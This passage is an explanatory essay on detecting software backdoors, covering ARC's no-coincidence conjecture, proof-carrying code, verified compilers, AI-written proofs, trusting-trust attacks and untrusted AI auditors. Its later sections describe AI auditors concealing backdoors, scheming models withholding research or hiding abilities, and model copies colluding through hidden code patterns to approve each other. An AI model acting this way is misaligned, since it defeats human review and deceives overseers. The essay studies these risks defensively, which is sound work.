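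The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. In auditing terms, the permitted inputs are those ending in n zeros, an output ending in n zeros is a violation, and P(C) means that C has no trigger.

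The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

- For every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

A random circuit here has n² layers. Each layer sends the 3n wires in random order into n gates, and each gate is a random choice from the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits.

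P would be an outrageous coincidence, as the case n = 20 shows. There are then 2^40 permitted inputs, about a trillion. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all possible bit strings, each permitted input has about a one in a million chance of being a trigger. A typical circuit therefore has about a million triggers, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 10^455,000. There are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of this size, so it is very unlikely that even one of them has P by luck.

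Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in 20 zeros into an output ending in 20 ones. The advice could describe this structure, and V could check it. If the conjecture is true, every circuit that is safe despite such odds has some feature that short advice can reveal and that nearly all random circuits lack, but this doesn't mean that anyone can find the advice.

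ARC's first version concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could handle those without any advice by trying a few random inputs. In the final version, a random circuit has many triggers, but only about one in 2^n permitted inputs is a trigger, so testing won't find them when n is large.

### How this differs from proving safety

If V had to reject every circuit that has a trigger, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, because deciding P(C) is coNP-hard. Given an ordinary circuit D, one can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z, leaves them unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D is unsatisfiable.

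ARC's researchers also expect NP ≠ coNP, so they think the difference between 99% and 100% matters. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Jacob Hilton of ARC explains that V only has to detect that a circuit is atypical in some way that could make it safe. For example, V might check whether the circuit has unusual proportions of each kind of gate.

V will therefore accept some unsafe circuits. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only the middle n bits of a permitted input affect whether it causes a violation. They have 2^n possible settings, each with a 1 in 2^n chance of causing one, so about 37% of such circuits have no trigger. V must accept these safe circuits, and if nothing distinguishes them from the other 63%, it will accept the unsafe ones too.

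This is a serious limitation for auditing because the second condition covers only circuits drawn at random, and an attacker can deliberately build one that V accepts. If V accepts a circuit, that would mean the circuit has a structure that could explain its safety, which is weaker than a proof.

The conjecture also doesn't apply when safety isn't surprising. In the stored-hash example, a program that stores a random value is almost certainly harmless, but there may be no short proof of this and no special reason for it. An auditor who relied on that probability would be wrong whenever the author had secretly stored the hash of a trigger.

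### Why ARC cares, and why others doubt it

Aaronson credits the underlying question to Paul Christiano, then at ARC. ARC wants to explain how neural networks behave well enough to estimate how often they will fail catastrophically, including failures too rare to show up in tests. A trained network does far better on its training data than a random one, and ARC believes such a surprising fact must have an explanation in the network's structure. The explanation needn't make sense to a human, as long as an algorithm can use it. ARC says it may lose faith in this belief and change its research direction if the conjecture is false.

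The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the ones with property P had very obvious structure. The experiments don't settle whether the same is true of large circuits. ARC also proved a similar principle for graphs with far more triangles than expected by chance, but concluded that the setting was too simple to be interesting.

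According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Aaronson is also sceptical. He suspects that when a network has such an unlikely property, the reason might usually be totally inscrutable. Both sides rely mainly on intuition. Gowers's principle comes from mathematics that people chose to study, where explanations may be easier to find than in an arbitrary circuit.

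### Random neural networks

Aaronson describes a version for neural networks. The network takes 2n bits and outputs n numbers, and the bad outcome is an output in which every number is negative. If a random network behaves like a random function, about 2^n inputs should produce an all-negative output. The question is whether every network with no such input has short advice that distinguishes it from nearly all random networks.

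This question makes sense only if random networks behave like random functions. Many don't, because their outputs for different inputs become almost identical as the signal passes through more layers. If one output of such a network is good, it is unsurprising that the others are good too.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows that in very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. The activation function is the function each unit applies to its total input.

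ReLU fails this test because its output is never negative. Its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, and subtracting that amount from every output makes it pass. The function tanh passes unchanged, since its positive and negative values cancel. The formula for the correlation between a unit's total inputs on two different inputs to the network gives these values for a starting correlation of 0.5:

| Layers passed | ReLU | Shifted ReLU |
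| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

With ReLU the correlation approaches 1, so a deep network treats the two inputs alike. With the shifted version it approaches 0.

Dunbar and Aaronson state their own version of the conjecture for tanh networks and take no position on whether it is true. The printed version has n input bits instead of 2n. With n bits, a random network would have about one bad input on average and none about 37% of the time. Having none would be too common to be a surprising coincidence, so the version with 2n bits is better.

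The result relies on an approximation, and the network may have to be exponentially wider than it is deep. The remaining dependence between outputs is also larger than in random reversible circuits. And the networks are untrained, so even a proof of the conjecture for them wouldn't directly cover the models people use.

### Whether anyone can settle it

The conjecture would be very hard to refute. If NP = coNP, it is true, as long as nearly all random circuits have triggers, so refuting it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* makes this point, although its author leans towards thinking the conjecture false. The post also shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% could be raised arbitrarily close to the share of random circuits that have triggers, though perhaps with a much longer running time.

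A critic also could not simply exhibit a family of safe circuits that have no short advice. To show that the circuits were safe, the critic would need a proof covering the whole family, and V could accept that proof as the advice. Neyman replied that a refutation might still show that every verifier fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit.

ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit is safe by luck. Researchers might still find a verifier that seems to work.

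As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

The same post accepts that obfuscation could hide a network's structure from anyone who sees only the finished weights. ARC therefore plans to record the structure as it forms during training, instead of searching for an explanation afterwards.

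## Requiring the author to prove the code safe

The author of a safe program usually knows why it is safe, so an auditor can require the author to supply a proof of safety that a computer can check quickly. The auditor then rejects any program without such a proof, instead of searching each program for a trigger.

Under this rule, it matters much less that some safe programs have no short proof, because their authors can write different programs with short proofs instead. For example, the pigeonhole login program is safe, but ordinary SAT solvers fail to prove it. Its author could move the password check to immediately before the line that grants access. The program would behave as before, but access would require a correct password whatever the formula's value, and the proof would take a few lines.

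A dishonest author can't prove a backdoored program safe. The program violates its specification, so a sound proof system (one that proves only true statements) contains no proof of its safety, however well the author has hidden the trigger. In the stored-hash example, the auditor no longer has to tell the backdoored program from the harmless one. The auditor rejects both, because even the harmless program's author almost certainly couldn't prove it safe.

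### Proof-carrying code

In the mid-1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee turned this rule into a working system called proof-carrying code. They wanted an operating system's kernel, the core that controls the whole machine, to be able to run a stranger's program safely. It works like this:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which lists what a program may do and under what conditions. For example, it might list the memory addresses that the program may read.
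2. The author writes the program and annotates each loop with an invariant, in this case a fact that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop.
3. A tool goes through the annotated program and produces a logical formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The author proves the formula, using any method, and sends the proof with the program.
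5. The receiver runs its own copy of the tool on the program it received, then checks that the proof establishes exactly the formula that the tool produced.
6. If the check succeeds, the receiver runs the program.

Because the receiver recomputes the formula, the author can't substitute a proof of an easier statement. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula usually changes and the proof is no longer valid. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy. The receiver therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program or who has handled it since.

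Necula and Lee tested the idea in 1996 on packet filters, small programs that select network messages. The kernel had to check each proof only once, which took one to three milliseconds. The filters then ran faster than those made with the usual methods, which kept checking or interpreting the code as it ran.

### A loop and its invariant

Loops are the difficult part of most proofs, because a program may go round a loop any number of times. This one adds up a list a of n numbers, stored at positions 0 to n − 1:

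```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

Suppose the policy is that the program may read only those n positions. The author supplies the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n, and the verification condition has three parts:

- The invariant holds at the start: if n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n.
- Every read is allowed: if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n.
- Each pass preserves the invariant: if 0 ≤ i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n.

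All three are true for whole numbers, and together they cover lists of every length. A bounded model checker would cover only lists up to its bound.

Suppose an attacker makes the program read a[i + 1000] whenever a[i] is 77, to reach a secret stored further along in memory. The author would have to prove that i + 1000 is less than n whenever i is, which is false for a list of ten numbers. Lying about the invariant doesn't help. If the author claims that i is always 0, proving that the loop preserves the invariant means proving "if i = 0, then i + 1 = 0", which has no proof either.

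### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux applies a similar rule to eBPF programs, which users load into the kernel to filter network traffic or monitor the machine. Before each program runs, a part of the kernel called the verifier tries to prove that it is safe. The author doesn't supply the proof, but must write a program simple enough for the verifier to prove safe.

The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the range of values each variable could have. Suppose a program takes a byte x from a network message and reads position x of a 16-byte buffer. Since x could be anything from 0 to 255, the verifier rejects the program. If the author adds a test so that the program reads the buffer only when x is less than 16, the verifier can confirm that every read is within the buffer.

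This method also rejects harmless programs. Suppose x is between 0 and 15, y is a copy of x, and the program reads position 15 + x − y. That position is always 15, but a checker that tracks only the two ranges computes a range of 0 to 30. The author then has to add a test that can never fail, or write the code another way. The verifier also limits how many instructions it will examine, so it can reject a safe program for being too complicated.

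Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues explain that bugs in the verifier cause it to reject safe programs and accept unsafe ones. The first error is a nuisance, but the second can give an attacker control of the machine. Earlier fuzzers detected such bugs only indirectly, for example when an accepted program later caused a memory error. Lyu and colleagues instead wrote down what each eBPF instruction does and what counts as safe, so they could directly check the verifier's decisions. The verifier is still large and changes quickly, and Help Net Security lists it among the places where Anthropic's model recently found new flaws.

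In proof-carrying code, the receiver only has to check the steps of a finished proof, which takes a much simpler program than finding the proof. Linux's approach is easier for authors but requires users to trust more code, as well as the compilers that translate approved eBPF programs into machine code. Researchers verifying those compilers found and fixed more than 30 new bugs.

### What seL4 and CompCert cost

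The safety policies so far cover a few rules about memory. Functional correctness, a much stronger property, means that a program does exactly what its specification requires on every input. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved this for seL4, a small operating system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. At 1,700 working hours a year, that is about four hours per line of code.

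The original proof assumed that several things were correct, including the C compiler, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware. Researchers later extended it to the compiled kernel, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program allows. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

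There is good evidence that CompCert's proof prevented errors. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs and looked for differences in how the compiled versions behaved. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code. After about six years of processor time, the only errors they had found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

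Proofs also need upkeep. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes memory-handling code that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code hadn't changed, but a newer version of the proving tool couldn't complete the proof. He estimated that repairing the proof would take several days, which he didn't have, so he gave the job to an AI agent.

### Proofs written by AI

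A proof checker makes it much safer to use an unreliable author. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again. The same applies to a model trying to deceive the user, as long as the user knows exactly what the checker has checked.

Models have become much better at writing proofs. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024) reports that a system called Baldur, combined with an earlier tool, succeeded on nearly 66% of its test problems. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which the model must write both the program and the proof from a formal specification. Ordinary language models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language that leaves much of the proof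 to an automatic solver. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the author usually has to supply more of the proof. The problems differed between languages, and newer models would probably do better.

In 2025 and 2026, people also began using models for much larger proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complicated steps by itself but needed an expert to manage the project. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou had Claude Opus 4.6 prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. She guided the model but wrote none of the proof. Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a closely related stage. The model used their proof as a template, so its success doesn't show that it could have written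 the original.

The largest project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or nearly 1.5 million lines per library on average.

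The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, so they already had test programs that pass generated inputs to the library. Claude turned these tests into specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such tests and show that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. A fuzzer could only ever try a tiny fraction of these inputs, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 of them.

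Attempting the proofs also exposed bugs that fuzzers had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and over 2 GB of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"). The guarantees cover only programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a simplified model of Linux. They would also do little against most backdoors, because a login program that accepts "let_me_in" finishes normally without a memory error.

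### Proofs about a blockchain's C++ code

Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, has proved properties specific to its own program. Monad accepts transactions before it has run those in the previous few blocks, so it has to use an out-of-date balance to check whether a user can pay the fee. To make this safe, the system reserves up to 10 units of Monad's currency in each account for fees. The main theorem is that every accepted transaction will be able to pay its fee when it runs, because one that couldn't could stop the whole chain.

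The first proof, in July 2025, took four person-weeks of manual work in the proof assistant Rocq. Category Labs thinks AI agents could now do more than 95% of that work and cut the time to under a week. Writing the proof exposed an error in the design before anyone had written the code. The design checked only the sender's balance after each transaction. But a transaction from Bob could run a program that emptied Alice's account, leaving her unable to pay for a transaction the system had already accepted. When Category Labs gave the same design document to Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, the model missed this error but found a different one.

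That proof covered a mathematical model of the design. The C++ code, written later, contained a bug that crashed a node on Monad's test network. Developers working on a different feature had changed what the program needed to record when it read a balance, and the new fee check didn't account for this. The proof was still valid, but the code no longer matched the model.

Claude Opus 4.8 didn't find this bug in repeated attempts when it had the code and the design document. Category Labs then gave it a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch, and the model produced a bogus one. But when asked to look for a counterexample to the specification, it found the bug. Category Labs has noticed elsewhere that agents can spend days trying to prove a false claim, yet find a counterexample quickly when asked for one. Category Labs now asks for counterexamples first and attempts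 a proof only when the model stops finding them.

Category Labs proves things about the code itself by using a tool that translates C++ into Rocq. The tool is deliberately simple, because an error in the translation would make the proof irrelevant. One of these proofs exposed a function that read past the end of one array into the next. The arrays were adjacent in memory, so the programmer expected this to work, but the C++ standard forbids it, and compilers may assume it never happens.

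A small test program has two arrays. It stores 123 at the start of the second, then runs a loop one step past the end of the first, which overwrites the 123 with 0. When compiled with optimisation, the program returned 123 even though the memory contained 0, because the compiler had assumed that the loop couldn't reach the second array. A reviewer who reads such code as its author intended will misjudge what it does.

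These are a few informal trials by a company with an interest in the method, and they concern accidental bugs. The proofs also assume seven properties of the system that runs the transactions, and they don't cover the Rust code that decides which transactions to accept.

### Specifications guessed from the code

Most software, including most code written by AI, has no formal specification. In *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models propose specifications and a bounded model checker tests them. Each function's specification is a contract stating what the function requires from its callers and what it guarantees in return.

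One of their examples is a function that reads four bytes starting at address p, without checking that four bytes are available there:

1. The model proposes that the function requires only that p is a valid-looking address, meaning that it isn't zero.
2. The model checker finds a counterexample, in which p points to fewer than four readable bytes.
3. The system checks whether any caller in the program could cause this. None could, because they all check the length first.
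4. The model strengthens the requirement to four readable bytes, and the model checker confirms that the function is now safe.
5. The system then checks each caller against the new requirement, without having to analyse the function again.

The last step lets the method handle large programs one function at a time. Sun and colleagues report that it found confirmed bugs in heavily tested libraries and in operating system and compiler code written by language models. As with other bounded model checking, a clean result holds only up to the chosen bounds. It also covers only callers visible to the system, so an outside program could still call the function with too few bytes.

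Sun and colleagues warn that a contract inferred from a function's own code can mistake an error for intended behaviour. This is a serious problem with backdoors. A model that reads the backdoored sudo might write a contract under which the password check succeeds if the password is correct or the text is "let_me_in". The code meets that contract, so the proof would be valid. To reduce this risk, their system also checks how callers use each function, but an attacker may have written the callers too.

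### When the specification permits the backdoor

The loop that adds up a list shows how a proof can be correct and still miss a backdoor. Suppose the numbers are payments, and an attacker adds a line that skips any payment of exactly 77. The program still reads only the n permitted positions, so the earlier proof still works almost unchanged. A stronger specification, that the final total equals the sum of the list, would expose the backdoor. Its proof needs the additional invariant that total is the sum of the first i numbers, which fails as soon as the program skips a payment.

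Even a specification that seems complete may leave something out. Requiring a correct password for access rules out a master password, but it doesn't forbid the login program from sending every password to the attacker. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. To create a backdoor, the attacker needs to think of only one harmful act that the specification doesn't prohibit.

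The danger is greater if the author of the code also writes the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. A model had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). Its translation made x a whole number. The translated claim is true, but only because no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. A dishonest author could do this on purpose, for example by proving that a login program is safe whenever the password has a negative length.

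Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, collect evidence that models often make such mistakes without intent to deceive. In one experiment, an agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another, language models that judged specifications written by other models missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

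Formal models of existing programs have the same weakness. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, it returned essentially a textbook description of the method Etcd is based on. This model passed every automatic check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, formal models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

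A person therefore still has to read the specification, though it may be much shorter than the code and the proof. They can test the specification by planting an obvious backdoor in the program and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak to exclude that backdoor.

### Bugs around verified code

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems that came with machine-checked proofs. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, coordinate data across several computers. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results:

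| Where the bug was | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Unverified code connecting the system to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

They found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered, but the proofs relied on assumptions that the surrounding code didn't satisfy. That code would be an obvious place for an attacker to put a backdoor, since the word "verified" might discourage people from examining it.

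Some of the specification errors were omissions. For example, IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request only once. The bugs in the tools were potentially worse, because they could let an incorrect program pass verification.

Proof checkers usually have a small core so that people can examine it thoroughly. Lean's core, called the kernel, has still had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel now has several versions in different programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The checker's reliability matters more as proofs grow too long for people to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran its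 checker on the code and declared full confidence in the result.

Running a second checker won't help if the proof describes something other than the program in use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves which language model produced a given reply. FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol with proofs in Lean, and running code, and its developers don't promise that the three agree. They provide two verifiers, a fast one for everyday use and a slow one proven correct in Lean. The two agreed on every test proof, which is evidence, but not proof, that they always will.

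### A compromised compiler

A proof about source code also doesn't cover what a compromised compiler does with it. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described the attack that Cohen hoped to defeat with rewritten programs. An infected compiler adds a master password to the login program and passes the infection on to new compilers. To set this up, an attacker writes both tricks into the compiler's source, compiles it, installs the result, and then restores the original source.

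Nobody who reads the source of either program will now find anything wrong. If they recompile the clean compiler source, they have to use the infected compiler, which produces another infected one. A proof that the login program's source is safe would be valid, but the installed program would still accept the master password. The backdoor is in the machine code, where a skilled person could find it, but as *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* points out, the compiler could also infect the tools people use to read machine code.

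David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a response that uses a second, independent compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler and S its source, and suppose A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles S.

1. Compile S with the independent compiler to get a new compiler, B. Its machine code differs from A's because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave as S specifies.
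2. Compile S again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is honest, A and B are two versions of the same program, so they produce the same output from S. That output is A itself, so C and A are identical. If A is infected, it adds the backdoor when it compiles S, but B doesn't, so C and A differ. The independent compiler can have bugs, or even a backdoor, as long as it compiles S correctly. Wheeler applied the method to the widely used compiler GCC and found a match. He also tested a Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate Thompson-style attack, and the comparison exposed it.

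The comparison works only if compiling the same source always gives exactly the same result. Ordinary builds often differ because they record details such as the date or a folder name. The Reproducible Builds project helps developers remove these differences, so that anyone can rebuild a program and confirm that the distributed copy matches. This can expose tampering with one build server. It doesn't expose Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same infected compiler, and neither rebuilding nor the compiler comparison exposes a backdoor in the inputs to the build. People who rebuilt xz from its release archive could all have got the same backdoored library.

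A verified compiler doesn't completely solve the problem either. CompCert's proof covers its source code, which users need another compiler to turn into a working program. The alternative is to prove the machine code itself safe, as Anthropic and Theorem did for RISC-V. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports what he believes is the first published proof of this kind to cover a complete run of a Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. A compiler can't invalidate such a proof, because it covers the instructions the compiler has already produced. Users still have to trust the proof's description of the processor and of Linux.

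## What an untrusted AI auditor can and cannot establish

Nobody has to trust an auditor who reports a backdoor and supplies its trigger. Anyone with the specification can run the program on that input and see the violation, even if the report came from a malicious AI model. The reliability of a report that found nothing depends on the auditor's skill and honesty, because an auditor who missed a backdoor or concealed one would send the same report.

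| What the auditor reports | What someone else can check |
| --- | --- |
| An input that gives access without a password | Run the program on that input |
| A line that accepts one stored hash for every account | Read that line and the code that leads to it |
| A proof that the program is safe | Run a proof checker and read the specification |
| No backdoor found | Only that the tests the auditor lists give the results it claims |

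A dishonest auditor can also mislead people with true reports. It could report ten genuine but minor bugs, earn a good reputation and leave out the backdoor. Every report would pass, because a check covers only what is reported. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith raises a similar worry about using AI systems for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Even if people can tell good research from bad, a scheming system might withhold good research it could have produced.

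### When one model writes and reviews the code

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. People can't carefully read code produced on that scale, so AI models will probably review much of it, and the reviewer may be the model that wrote it.

Two reviewers that each miss 20% of flaws will both miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same flaws. Running the same model again can catch flaws it missed by chance, but not flaws it never detects. A model that checks its code while writing has probably also removed many of the flaws it can detect, so a copy of it would find a smaller share of the remaining flaws than of the flaws in other authors' code.

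Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents could fill alignment research with systematic, undetected errors even if none of them was trying to sabotage it. They attribute this risk to tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding what a program's specification should forbid can be such a task, though testing the program against a written specification is not. The paper argues that these errors could occur but doesn't measure them. For code, researchers could measure how often models miss the same flaws by giving several models identical code with planted flaws and comparing what each one misses.

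A malicious model could leave an innocent-looking pattern in its code that its copies would recognise as a request to approve the code. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, tells Patel in the interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that many safety schemes rely on one AI to police others, and that they fail if all the AIs pursue the same forbidden outcome together. Using a reviewing model from another developer should reduce this risk, although models trained on similar data may still share some blind spots.

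### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

Plans to supervise AI with AI often assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) argued that this holds across many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and customers can choose a smartphone they couldn't build. He also cited the belief that NP is larger than P. Someone who is told which input triggers a bug and which line causes it can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it.

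Leike acknowledged that a model can report real bugs and still miss others. He therefore divided tasks into levels. People can reliably evaluate a level-one task, such as a simple bug report, by themselves. To evaluate a level-two task, they need an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. Evaluating a whole codebase is level two, because a person could do it with an assistant that found every bug. But if demonstrating a bug takes a complicated test case, people may need another assistant to check the test case. Leike described knowing when to trust the assistant as a core open problem.

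This approach is part of scalable oversight, which Leike defined in his interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, as a set of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far such techniques can go. For example, he doubts they would enable average online crowd workers to evaluate new string theory research.

In his interview with Patel, Shulman describes an exploit that people can verify by its result. An AI gets the keyboard of a computer with no network connection, and has to take control of the machine and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, everyone knows that the AI found a way in, even if nobody understands how. Shulman concludes that people can confirm significantly more than they can do themselves.

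If no banana appears, the computer may be secure, or the AI may lack the skill or be hiding it. Shulman thinks a model is relatively unlikely to hide an ability while its training directly rewards it for success, though he would still test for this. His argument gives some reason to trust an auditor on the kinds of flaw it was trained to find, but less reason to trust it on backdoors that nobody knew about during training, because it wasn't rewarded for finding those.

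### Objections

Leike mentioned some exceptions from cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. The stored-hash backdoor exploits the same kind of exception.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth raises a broader objection in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He argues that most of the goods in his house have flaws that make his life worse and that he didn't notice when he bought them. For example, a badly positioned screen can cause a sore neck hours later. Customers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws. He expects the same problem when people delegate alignment work to AI, because they won't know which properties to check.

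Some readers replied that Wentworth was attacking a different claim. They argued that judging a refrigerator only has to be easier for a customer than building one, not easy. Wentworth answered that delegation fails if survival depends on even one property that is hard to verify. His answer applies to code, since an attacker may need only one backdoor.

A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment* adds that choosing work because it looks good to a reviewer also rewards work that fools the reviewer. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 100 of them flawed, and a reviewer rejects 90 of the flawed ones and accepts everything else. Of the 910 accepted programs, ten are flawed, or about 1.1%. If developers train the model to get its programs accepted, it learns to avoid the flaws the reviewer catches. It has no incentive to avoid the others, which may become more common if they save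 work or make a program look better.

### Code written to pass inspection

The Underhanded C Contest shows how misleading readable code can be. Competitors write short, clear C programs that look innocent but secretly misbehave, for example by miscounting votes. The 2015 contest concerned software for checking nuclear warheads. Linus Åkesson's winning program could make an inspector accept a fake warhead as real, according to the contest's organiser in the Nuclear Threat Initiative press release *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*.

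Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, quotes an explanation of the trick. One line in a shared file changed the size of a number type from four bytes to eight, but only some parts of the program used that file. One of those parts passed a list of eight-byte numbers to a part that expected four-byte ones. The second part read each number as two, and every other value came out as zero. A reviewer could read each part separately and find nothing wrong.

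Wheeler, who developed the compiler-comparison method described earlier, studied 40 entries from the 2004 Obfuscated V Contest, whose programs had to miscount votes while appearing to count them correctly. He chose five simple countermeasures, including compiler warnings, a tool that detects memory errors, and a ban on names that confuse the letter l with the digit 1. Together, the five caught 30 entries. A compiler warning should have caught one more but failed, apparently because of a compiler bug. Wheeler judged that six of the remaining nine would look suspicious to a human reviewer.

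That left three entries, one of which checked twice whether a vote was "n" instead of checking for both "n" and "N". The countermeasures would probably work less well on new code, because Wheeler chose them after studying the entries. An attacker who knew about them could also test a program against them before releasing it. But the result shows that code can fool a human reader and still fail checks that take very little effort.

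Wheeler also found that a flaw can be hard to locate even for someone who knows the code is malicious and has a hint. For four entries, the organisers' published explanation was wrong or misleading, or described an attack that wasn't in the published code. One explanation attributed a miscount of votes to a letter O used in place of a zero. The program did contain that letter, but a different error caused the miscount by assigning every vote to one of the first two rows of a table.

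An AI auditor's explanation could be wrong in the same way and still sound convincing. A set of sample votes that the program miscounts is better evidence, because anyone can count them by hand and compare the result with the program's.

### Experiments with AI critiques

In an early OpenAI experiment that Leike described, people looked for flaws in summaries, with or without critiques written by a language model. The critiques helped them find more flaws in summaries written by an AI model, summaries written by people, and summaries to which a person had deliberately added flaws. Leike called the effect fairly subtle and noted that the deliberate flaws may not have been hard to find.

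Leike also proposed a test that would suit code. Experimenters take a real piece of work, make a second version with a subtle flaw, and show each reviewer one of the two versions at random, with or without an AI assistant. They then record whether the reviewer finds the flaw. Someone in the audience objected that reviewers might detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be difficult to prevent.

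In the xz experiment described earlier, GPT-5 mini succeeded only with AI help. The people who audited sabotaged research code also had help from language models, but that experiment has no results for people working without it.

Testers can also plant backdoors to measure how far to trust an auditor that reports finding none. An auditor that missed 3% of backdoors would find all of 100 planted ones only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence that the auditor misses fewer than 3% of backdoors of that kind. But a dishonest auditor that could tell planted backdoors from real ones could report only the planted ones.

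### Questioning a prover

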